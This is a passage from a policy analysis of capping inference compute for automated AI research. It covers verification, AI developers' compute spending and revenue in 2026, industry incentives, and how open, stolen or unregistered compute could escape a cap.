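These times assume strong political support, so the two years since the report haven't necessarily brought the methods two years closer. The most informative methods are among those that take longest. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology, for example if inspectors live at a data centre and read the code. But a state that would resist a neutral data centre would probably resist resident inspectors even more.

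Harack and colleagues also judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but think they could after five years of serious effort. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread. Devices outside the chips, such as those on network cables, might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about these devices. They expect that a state could get around the technical layers inside and outside the chips until research has advanced substantially and independent teams have tried to break them. The two views are compatible, because engineers may be able to build a device in months, but a rival government would take years to trust it.

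Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to reduce the need for that trust. They specify a gateway for a data centre's cables that splits the light in the optical fibres to give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither has to rely on a processor made by the other. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. The device would do the hashing in the procedure above, but the two sides would still need a neutral data centre to check the data.

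An agreement that had to take effect in 2027 would rely mainly on inspectors, slower network connections and whistleblowers. Of these, only whistleblowers, or inspectors allowed to read the agents' work, could show whether the inference was for research.

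## How commercial demand for inference affects a cap

A ceiling on all inference is the easiest limit for inspectors to check, but it also covers the chips that serve customers. A research cap, meaning a limit on the compute a developer may use for capabilities research, would leave more chips for serving customers. Developers might still oppose a research cap as well as a ceiling, because they value research enough to spend most of their compute on it while customers wait.

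### Where the compute goes now

The best figures come from Anthropic's S-1 prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses it to estimate how the company divided its compute bill. The estimates are upper and lower bounds because Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
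|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Paying customers' share fell while revenue grew 14-fold, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. Each dollar spent serving them brought in about $1.14 in early 2025 and $6.84 a year later. The Financial Times puts the customer share at about 25%, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026).

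OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute and $2 billion on inference in 2024. Longterm Wiki's summary traces the estimate to reports in The Information and The New York Times. Epoch AI calculates that final training runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million. A rule that limited only those runs would have left more than 90% of OpenAI's research compute unrestricted.

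Estimates built on press reports can be fairly accurate. Epoch AI took its figures for Anthropic's 2025 finances from The Information, which had reported projected revenue of $4.5 billion. The prospectus later gave $4.6 billion.

A developer can't always move customer compute to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control the chips used for this. Anthropic pays for that capacity and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the capacity. If a regulator required a minimum share of compute to serve customers and checked it using each company's own accounts, Anthropic could count the cloud partners' chips, but OpenAI could not under its pre-2026 accounting.

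### One developer under each cap

Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and divides them as Anthropic divided its spending in early 2026. Then 270,000 serve paying customers, 70,000 serve free users and 660,000 do everything else. No developer publishes how many of the 660,000 run agents, evaluations and reinforcement learning attempts, but if we guess 200,000, then 540,000 chips run inference in total.

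The table assumes a price of $10 an hour for each H100-equivalent serving paying customers. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its fleet averaged 1.5 million over the next six months and 27% of it served paying customers, those chips ran for about 1.8 billion hours in total and earned about $9 an hour each. The figure is $14 if the fleet averaged 1 million chips and $7 if it averaged 2 million.

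| Rule | Chips for paying customers | Chips for internal inference | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 270,000 | 200,000 | $24 billion |
| Ceiling of 400,000 on all inference, customers lose chips | 130,000 | 200,000 | $11 billion |
| Ceiling of 400,000 on all inference, internal work loses chips | 270,000 | 60,000 | $24 billion |
| Research cap of 200,000, freed chips earn $10 an hour | 730,000 | Up to 200,000 | $64 billion |
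| Research cap of 200,000, freed chips earn $5 an hour | 730,000 | Up to 200,000 | $44 billion |

Under the ceiling, the developer would lose $12 billion a year in sales if it protected its research agents, and none if it cut the agents instead. A chip in the earlier example runs ten copies, so taking it away from customers costs about $1 per copy per hour, and a research agent is worth keeping if its work is worth more than that. With very long contexts, a chip might run a fortieth as many copies, which would raise the cost to $40 per copy per hour and make the choice much harder. But a developer that thinks its agents are bringing the next model closer may consider even $40 a low price, so customers would probably bear a good part of the cut.

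Revenue could still grow under the ceiling, because developers can drop free users, favour customers who pay more and make their models cheaper to run. If Anthropic had spent no more on serving in early 2026 than in early 2025, but had still earned $6.84 per dollar of that spending, its revenue would have been about $7 billion. That is well below the actual $16.3 billion, but still six times the previous year's revenue. The developer could also use the 140,000 chips that the ceiling frees from inference for training and experiments, so the rule would hurt customers without necessarily idling any hardware.

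Under the research cap, the extra revenue depends on how far prices fall. Paying customers get 2.7 times as many chips as before, so the developer earns more than it did without the cap if all its customer chips average more than about $3.70 an hour, 63% below the price before the cap. If only one developer is capped, it might sell that much more without cutting its price so far. But if the cap applies to every large developer, they will all offer the freed capacity at about the same time, which makes the $5 row, or an even lower price, more plausible than the $10 row.

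Customers therefore do better under the research cap in the short run. They get cheaper access and looser usage limits, but they wait longer for better models.

So far, researchers' coding agents probably use few chips that would otherwise serve customers. Epoch AI found that spending on these agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. At October's typical $2,400 a day each, a hypothetical 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million worth of agents annually, valued at the prices customers pay. Growth may well slow before then, but another six months of doubling would raise that to $38 billion a year, and agents would be competing with customers for a large part of the chip fleet.

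### Whether customers would buy the freed capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters, whose figure Inc. Russia repeats. That would leave about $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's later accounts are consistent with the $65 billion figure, showing third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

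Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. About 250 had each brought in at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. OpenAI has a much larger consumer business, and ChatGPT was already handling an estimated 4 billion messages a day in late 2025.

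Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". OpenAI claimed in an April 2026 investor memo that its early purchases of compute let it keep up with demand better than Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Companies looking for investors have an obvious reason to say that demand exceeds supply, but outsiders saw a shortage too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand even at record spending, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

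Anthropic also paid extra for more capacity. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), the company named this as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million.

However, the shortage is partly Anthropic's own choice. It could have served more customers in early 2026 by moving chips out of research, but it didn't, even though each dollar spent on serving brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. Either the next customers would have paid far less than the average one, or Anthropic expected the research to be worth more than the sales it gave up. In the first case, the $10 row of the table is much too optimistic. In the second, a capped developer loses research that it values more than the extra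 revenue, so it has reason to resist the cap even if it can sell the use of every freed chip.

Evidence from the autumn makes the optimistic case harder to believe. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports a calculation by Henry Blodget, a former stock analyst, that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Usage rather than subscriptions supplied 83% of revenue in the first half of the year, so customers can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic attributes the slowdown to seasonal effects, though these are more typical of mature businesses.

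Anthropic's compute bill grew much faster than its revenue between the second and third quarters. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion, compared with about $5.6 billion implied by the second-quarter accounts. Revenue rose by 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. The costlier short-term contracts explain some of that drop, and Anthropic may have used many of the new chips for research. Still, if a shortage of chips were the company's only problem, such a large increase in compute spending should have raised revenue more.

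Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its other products is nearing saturation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead attributes the slower growth to models that compared badly with OpenAI's, and expected growth to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If he is right, customers want more inference but buy it from whoever has the better model. A developer could then sell the capacity freed by a research cap only if its rivals were under the same cap.

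### Bills that come due anyway

On 29 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had committed to pay at least $518 billion over a decade for compute it hadn't yet received, with about 80% of that non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The report, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, is based on a confidential draft of the prospectus seen by Reuters. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. Most of the rest is a deal with Elon Musk's xAI that Anthropic can largely cancel at 90 days' notice.

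The total has since grown. The public version of the prospectus left it blank, and the press added up the listed deals and got roughly $800 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that this sum mixes firm commitments with possible spending, so comparing it directly with $518 billion is misleading. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that Anthropic published its own figure, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. The 80% share applies to the September total, not to the $895.4 billion.

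Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, puts OpenAI's planned compute at $750 billion. OpenAI had not published a prospectus to check this figure against. Epoch AI (2026) says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Fixed bills give a developer a strong reason to sell any compute it can't use. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If a research cap idled 460,000 of a developer's chips, the developer would still owe rent on them, so selling their compute at any price above the cost of electricity and sales would be better than switching them off. The developer would therefore want a research cap that let it keep selling, and would fight a general ceiling much harder because that would reduce what it could sell without reducing its bills.

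This pull is weaker for chips that a developer can hand back. Anthropic's contract with xAI, now called SpaceXAI, covers up to $120.5 billion and costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Under a research cap, it might prefer to leave rather than cut prices to attract enough demand for the chips. But the chips would return to SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, so a cap that covered only Anthropic would give a competitor more compute.

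Some investors think slower progress would hardly matter commercially. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures told the Economic Times that current models are good enough for the existing market, and that 20% to 30% slower improvement wouldn't change the economics, according to Inc. Russia. In his view, growth can come from more users, more products and agents that work for longer, all of which need inference. He has a financial interest, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic since 2023 and its stake is worth around $14 billion. The slowdown he describes is also mild. Dean and Larsen's example of compute reallocation cuts the compute for capabilities research by 70%, which could easily slow progress by more than 30%, even if it slowed progress by much less than 70%.

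### Why developers might still resist

A developer that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and staff to rivals with better models. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says this is why nobody wants to slow down first. She notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. When research is automated, a developer that pauses can fall further behind, because a rival's agents could do several months' worth of research during a one-month pause.

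In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will pace development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The company treats AI that builds better AI as central to its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A cap on every leading company would remove much of this objection, and the company in front might even favor the cap. A company that is behind would still object, because it would lose its best chance of catching up.

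Share prices also reflect expectations of rapid progress. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is 22 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Selling capacity freed by a research cap could raise revenue soon, and investors might welcome that. But such a high valuation also depends on what Anthropic will sell in five or ten years, which the cap would make less certain. Ordinary shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to resist a cap, since its founders hold 50.1% of the vote, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

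Chips switched to selling inference may also earn less. Large training clusters have fast connections between chips that inference barely uses, so a developer selling inference from them gets no return on part of what it paid for. Customer demand also rises and falls during the day, while research can run at any hour. A developer with a shared pool of chips can run research when demand is low, but under a strict cap some of that capacity would probably go unsold.

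### How sales can feed later research

Compute reallocation sends chips to customers, but some of the revenue can fund research. In the cautious row of the table, freed chips earn $5 an hour and bring in an extra $20 billion a year. At Anthropic's rates, about 19 cents of each dollar goes on partners, marketing and free users, leaving $16 billion. If a fleet of 1.5 million H100-equivalents costs what Anthropic paid for compute in early 2026, each costs about $12,000 a year. The $16 billion would therefore pay for around 1.4 million more.

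Under a 20% share limit, the developer could put about 270,000 of the new chips into research. Its research fleet would grow from 200,000 to 470,000 chips, which is 71% of its size before the cap. A fixed limit of 200,000 would prevent this growth, because all the new chips would have to serve customers or do exempt work.

The calculation overstates the effect if developers can already get the money elsewhere. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with the company's buildout. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its listing raised more. For a company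 in that position, the supply of chips matters more than another $16 billion. Customer revenue would matter more if a cap made investors less willing to provide money.

Customer traffic also supplies text to train on. In the example, the cap raises the number of chips serving paying customers from 270,000 to 730,000. If the developer trained on a tenth of that traffic, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical breakdown, the text would represent the output of 73,000 chips instead of 27,000, and 73,000 chips is more than a third of the research allowance. The developer would get more training data the more chips it moved to customers, unless the cap counted this compute as research, as Dean and Larsen would, or banned the training, as the AI Futures Project would.

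Other developers can be customers too, and some train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation brings Anthropic revenue, though the company is trying to limit it and hasn't said how much it earns this way. If a research cap made inference cheap and plentiful, distillation would become cheaper too.

Without a rule, freed compute may never reach customers. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. The restriction was a short security measure and not a test of a real cap, but it suggests that researchers get spare chips before customers do.

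### Who supports a slowdown

Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not ask for a cap. In his September essay, Amodei urged the industry to slow down (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). On the day of the listing he went further and promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" without bending to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). That promise is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which makes pacing depend on the rest of the industry. Investors can't tell from the two statements what the company would do if a competitor pulled ahead.

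The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It has no legal force. The reported terms do not include a slowdown, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. An external auditor could one day check whether a company stays within a compute cap, but the accord does not set one.

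Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won both houses in November, and Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) predicts that AI regulation will be near the top of their agenda in January. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across party lines, think AI is moving too fast. Advocacy organisations have also gone to court, accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

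Companies with much of the money in AI oppose inference caps, though not all caps equally. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. They also supply Anthropic with chips or cloud capacity, or make the chips. A cap on all inference would reduce what they can sell. A cap on inference for AI research that lets the chip fleet keep growing would cost them much less, and they might accept it if they believed customers would buy the capacity.

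That growth could also lose the research cap some of its likely supporters. Many of November's candidates campaigned against data centres, which compete with households for electricity and land whether their chips are used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Voters who want fewer data centres get nothing from a rule that moves compute from researchers to customers, and may prefer the general ceiling, which the industry would fight hardest.

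## Open weights, stolen models and unregistered hardware

A research cap applies only to the companies and chips it covers, and inference can escape it in three ways. Anyone can run a model whose developer has published the weights. A state or a criminal group can run weights it has stolen. And a company can run models on chips that are missing from the regulator's register because they were smuggled, are in another country, or belong to owners who each have too few to report.

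Automated AI research at scale requires a capable model, enough chips to run many copies of it, and compute for experiments. Open weights, a stolen model or unregistered hardware alone would not provide all three.

| Route | Capable model | Chips for copies | Compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes, but some months behind the best | No | No |
| Stolen weights | Yes, possibly a model not yet released | No | No |
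| Unregistered chips | No | Yes, from a few hundred to over a million | Yes, but chips running experiments can't also run copies |

A serious evader would therefore combine routes, for instance by running an open model on rented chips.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's newer *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's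 Ergo.

The lag is longer for some skills. In cybersecurity, the best open model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed models. Leading developers use their best models internally first, so open models are further behind the models that do research inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

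Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. This isn't a reliable forecast, because open developers learn partly from the outputs of closed models, and copying alone can't put them ahead. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

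It is less clear how well open models can do AI research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But Mozilla found in its first report, summarised in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), that open models were about level with closed models in coding and behind in reasoning, agent tasks and finding information in long texts, all of which an automated researcher needs.

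Even a six-month lag between open and closed models is shorter than the age limit in some proposed caps. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month age rule, developers in December 2026 could do AI research only with models from early March or before, while anyone could download a model that scored as well as the closed models of September. Outsiders would then have a better model for research, though the capped developers would still have far more chips.

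A government can't recall published weights. In June 2026, @IT reports, an American export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so the service became unavailable to everyone. Such an order couldn't have cut off access to a model that users had already downloaded. A cap imposed after release would have to target the chips or the companies that host open models for others.

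Those hosts are already large. Cloutier and colleagues say that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that outside developers sent through OpenAI at the end of March. The million chips in the earlier worked example would generate about 43 trillion output tokens a day. Most of Fireworks' tokens are probably input, which takes less computation than output, so its fleet may be much smaller than a million chips. But a cap that covered only developers would let a customer without any chips of its own rent an automated research workforce from such a host.

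Future models may be less open. The research firm RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). Moonshot AI also attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. The US government has little control over this, because nearly all the largest and best open models are Chinese. When the White House suggested in July that it might ban American companies from using them, 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

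### A cluster at the American limit

In November 2026 the US government restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Small amounts need no licence. ChinaTalk puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s, which makes it a convenient example of a cluster that a regulator has chosen to ignore. With the assumptions of the worked example, such a cluster runs

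(760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 50) = 7,600 copies.

| Workforce | H100-equivalents running copies | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster at the American limit | 760 | 7,600 |
| Developer limited to 100,000 copies | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Developer using a research cap of 200,000 chips only for agents | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Developer's whole fleet | 1 million | 10 million |

The cluster is tiny compared with a frontier developer's fleet, but not compared with the automated workforce of 2026. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents in August, of which perhaps 6,000 were working at any one time. Anthropic seems to pay roughly $12,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 760 of them would cost about $9 million a year. A small buyer would pay more, but a start-up or a well-funded criminal group could probably still afford it.

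Together the copies write about 33 billion tokens a day. If a day of one researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, they would do the work of 66,000 people. If each automated researcher instead needed as many tokens as a typical OpenAI researcher's agents used in October, they would do the work of about 800. Very long contexts could reduce the number of copies from 7,600 to 190.

That leaves no chips for experiments. If the group set aside half its chips for experiments, it could run 3,800 copies and would have 47 sets of eight H100s to experiment on. In Barnett's study, eight H100s were enough for about half of the past innovations in pre-training. The group could also improve an open model with further training, or write better tools for its agents. But it couldn't build a frontier model from scratch. At 40% of peak speed, the whole cluster would need over five weeks for a training run of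 10²⁴ FLOP and about ten years for one of 10²⁶.

How much such a group could discover depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Suppose its copies do as much research work as a leading developer's staff did before automation, but the group has a thousandth of that developer's experiment compute. The production function used earlier implies that the group would progress at about a third of the developer's pace if labour and experiment compute are substitutes (ρ = +0.6), and at about 1% if they are complements (ρ = −0.2).

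A cap on copies slows a developer most when labour is a good substitute for experiments, but that is also when small clusters outside the cap matter most, which complicates the case for the cap. A dozen groups that shared their results could then find useful methods, and a developer with a large training cluster could adopt them. If experiments are the bottleneck, a regulator can more safely ignore groups of this size.

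Hardware scattered in still smaller amounts is less of a worry, because the best open models don't fit on it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that, on a general index of model ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. A thousand people with one chip each could coordinate their agents over the internet, but the agents would be much weaker.

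### What the rental rule covers

The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and that it should keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. Before the rule, a Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia.

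The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed the limit. An unenforced rule from January 2025 would have allowed each customer more than twice as much a year without a licence.

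TPP measures arithmetic, so it is an imperfect guide to inference. Four racks, each with 72 GB200 chips, stay below the limit. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, each rack can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 and short contexts. Four racks could therefore run 32,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, over four times as many as in the H100 calculation.

A larger gap is that the limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 750 H100s from each of 100 unconnected data centres, it could run 750,000 copies on 75,000 H100s. Splitting a large training run this way would be very hard, but research agents need to exchange only text. BIS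 could perhaps argue that software coordinating the agents links the data centres, but the definition doesn't obviously cover such software and seems to have been written with operators' networks in mind.

The rule is otherwise strict. It covers access through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't answer, that counts as a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before shipping. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

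The rule has wide exceptions, though. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips there, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show a user next. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with likely Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS will have to check that ByteDance's chips are ranking videos rather than running agents, which is much the same problem as separating customer inference from research inference.

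The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

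The rule loosens controls on model weights, however, by formally removing their export classification, as Morrison Foerster notes. This changes little in practice, because BIS had said in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that control. But a regulator worried about inference abroad would want to control both chips and weights.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies rent far more than a few hundred chips. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. These chips could run 12 million copies under the worked example's assumptions.

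ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it estimated that over a third of all compute was rented. The newer, lower estimate uses a different model of Chinese compute, so it doesn't show that companies rented less. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, supports the general picture. It suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories can only rent or smuggle.

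Chips rented on this scale are fairly easy to find. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An American cap could miss these chips because they are not held by the companies it covers, but inspectors would be unlikely to miss them if Malaysia allowed inspections.

Smuggled chips are harder to find than rented ones, and there is no reliable estimate of their total number, but the companies under suspicion are large. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $25,000 per H100-equivalent, that would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, though they may not all have reached Chinese companies. Nvidia's B300 chips were also recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's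 *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

The rental rule could reduce this supply if BIS enforces it. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule blocks delays the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly over a month, measured at the end of 2028. Blocking half of it would therefore delay growth by five or six months. Exemptions for recommender systems, generous licensing and intermediaries could all shorten the delay. ChinaTalk also asks whether laboratories that lose chips will try harder to steal weights and algorithms from American ones.

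### Stolen weights

A stolen model can be better than any available for download, and may be one its developer has not released. The AI Futures Project judges that American AI companies are far from secure against a determined state. If that is right, such a state could steal a model, and an inference cap on the developer would not limit how many copies the state runs.

A thief can still run only as many copies as its own chips allow. A criminal group with 760 H100-equivalents could run 7,600 copies of the stolen model, and a state with a million could run 10 million. Both would also need engineers who can run a very large model without the developer's software, unless they stole the software too. Stolen algorithms may be more useful than weights to a group short of chips. A better training method takes up almost no storage space and stays useful after the stolen model is out of date.

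Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that theft becomes less worthwhile when models need a lot of inference. He imagined training stalling at the level of GPT-4 while developers make models think 100 times longer. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the inference. Inference would be most of the cost for anyone using the model as widely as its developer does.

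Publishing the weights of a model that was expensive to train but is cheap to run gives users most of its value free. If most of the model's ability comes from long thinking, however, every user has to pay for the compute that thinking requires. Ord concluded that open models would become less useful and less dangerous.

His argument works well against small groups. By his rule of thumb, making a model think 100 times longer is worth about 25 times more pre-training, but it also cuts the number of tasks a given set of chips can handle at once to 1%. The cluster of 760 could handle only as many tasks at once as 76 ordinary copies. A state's 10 million would shrink to 100,000, which is still a large workforce.

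The main reply is that inference keeps getting cheaper. According to @IT's summary of Mozilla's report, the price of output at GPT-4's level fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in 36 months, which is a 50-fold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, after about three and a half years, a hundred times as much thinking would cost no more than the original amount did.

Three and a half years is a long time in AI. A thief with a fixed stock of chips also gains less than the fall in price suggests, because part of that fall comes from newer hardware and thinner profit margins. Without a cap, a stolen model would be far out of date before it became cheap to run. Under a cap, the best models improve more slowly, so a stolen one stays close to the frontier for longer while its running costs fall. Cheaper inference therefore weakens Ord's argument more with a cap than without one.

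Ord's first scenario also left out reinforcement learning, which is now much of what developers do. Reinforcement learning uses large amounts of inference during training and puts the results into the weights, so a thief gets the benefit without having to run that inference. Ord treated this as a separate scenario with more ambiguous effects. To the extent that developers have followed it, stolen weights are more valuable than his first scenario implies.

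### Whether a domestic cap hands China the lead

If only American companies accept a cap, Chinese ones can keep going at full speed. The AI Futures Project takes this objection seriously but thinks the US has room to slow down for a while. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If China seemed about to dominate, the US could speed up again.

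Slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal. The project warns that a race with today's security could end with China getting superhuman models right after American companies build them. If the companies used a slowdown to protect their weights, the project thinks the American lead at the superhuman level could even be larger than in a race. But a cap doesn't improve security by itself, and if a company slowed down but left its weights badly protected, they would still be stolen, just later.

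The evidence on how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying is indirect. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the lag of open models should have grown if Chinese developers had continued at their old pace. It was still about four months in September, and some measures since then are lower. Copying would explain why Chinese developers sped up too, but so would their own use of AI in research, which a domestic US cap would do much less to limit.

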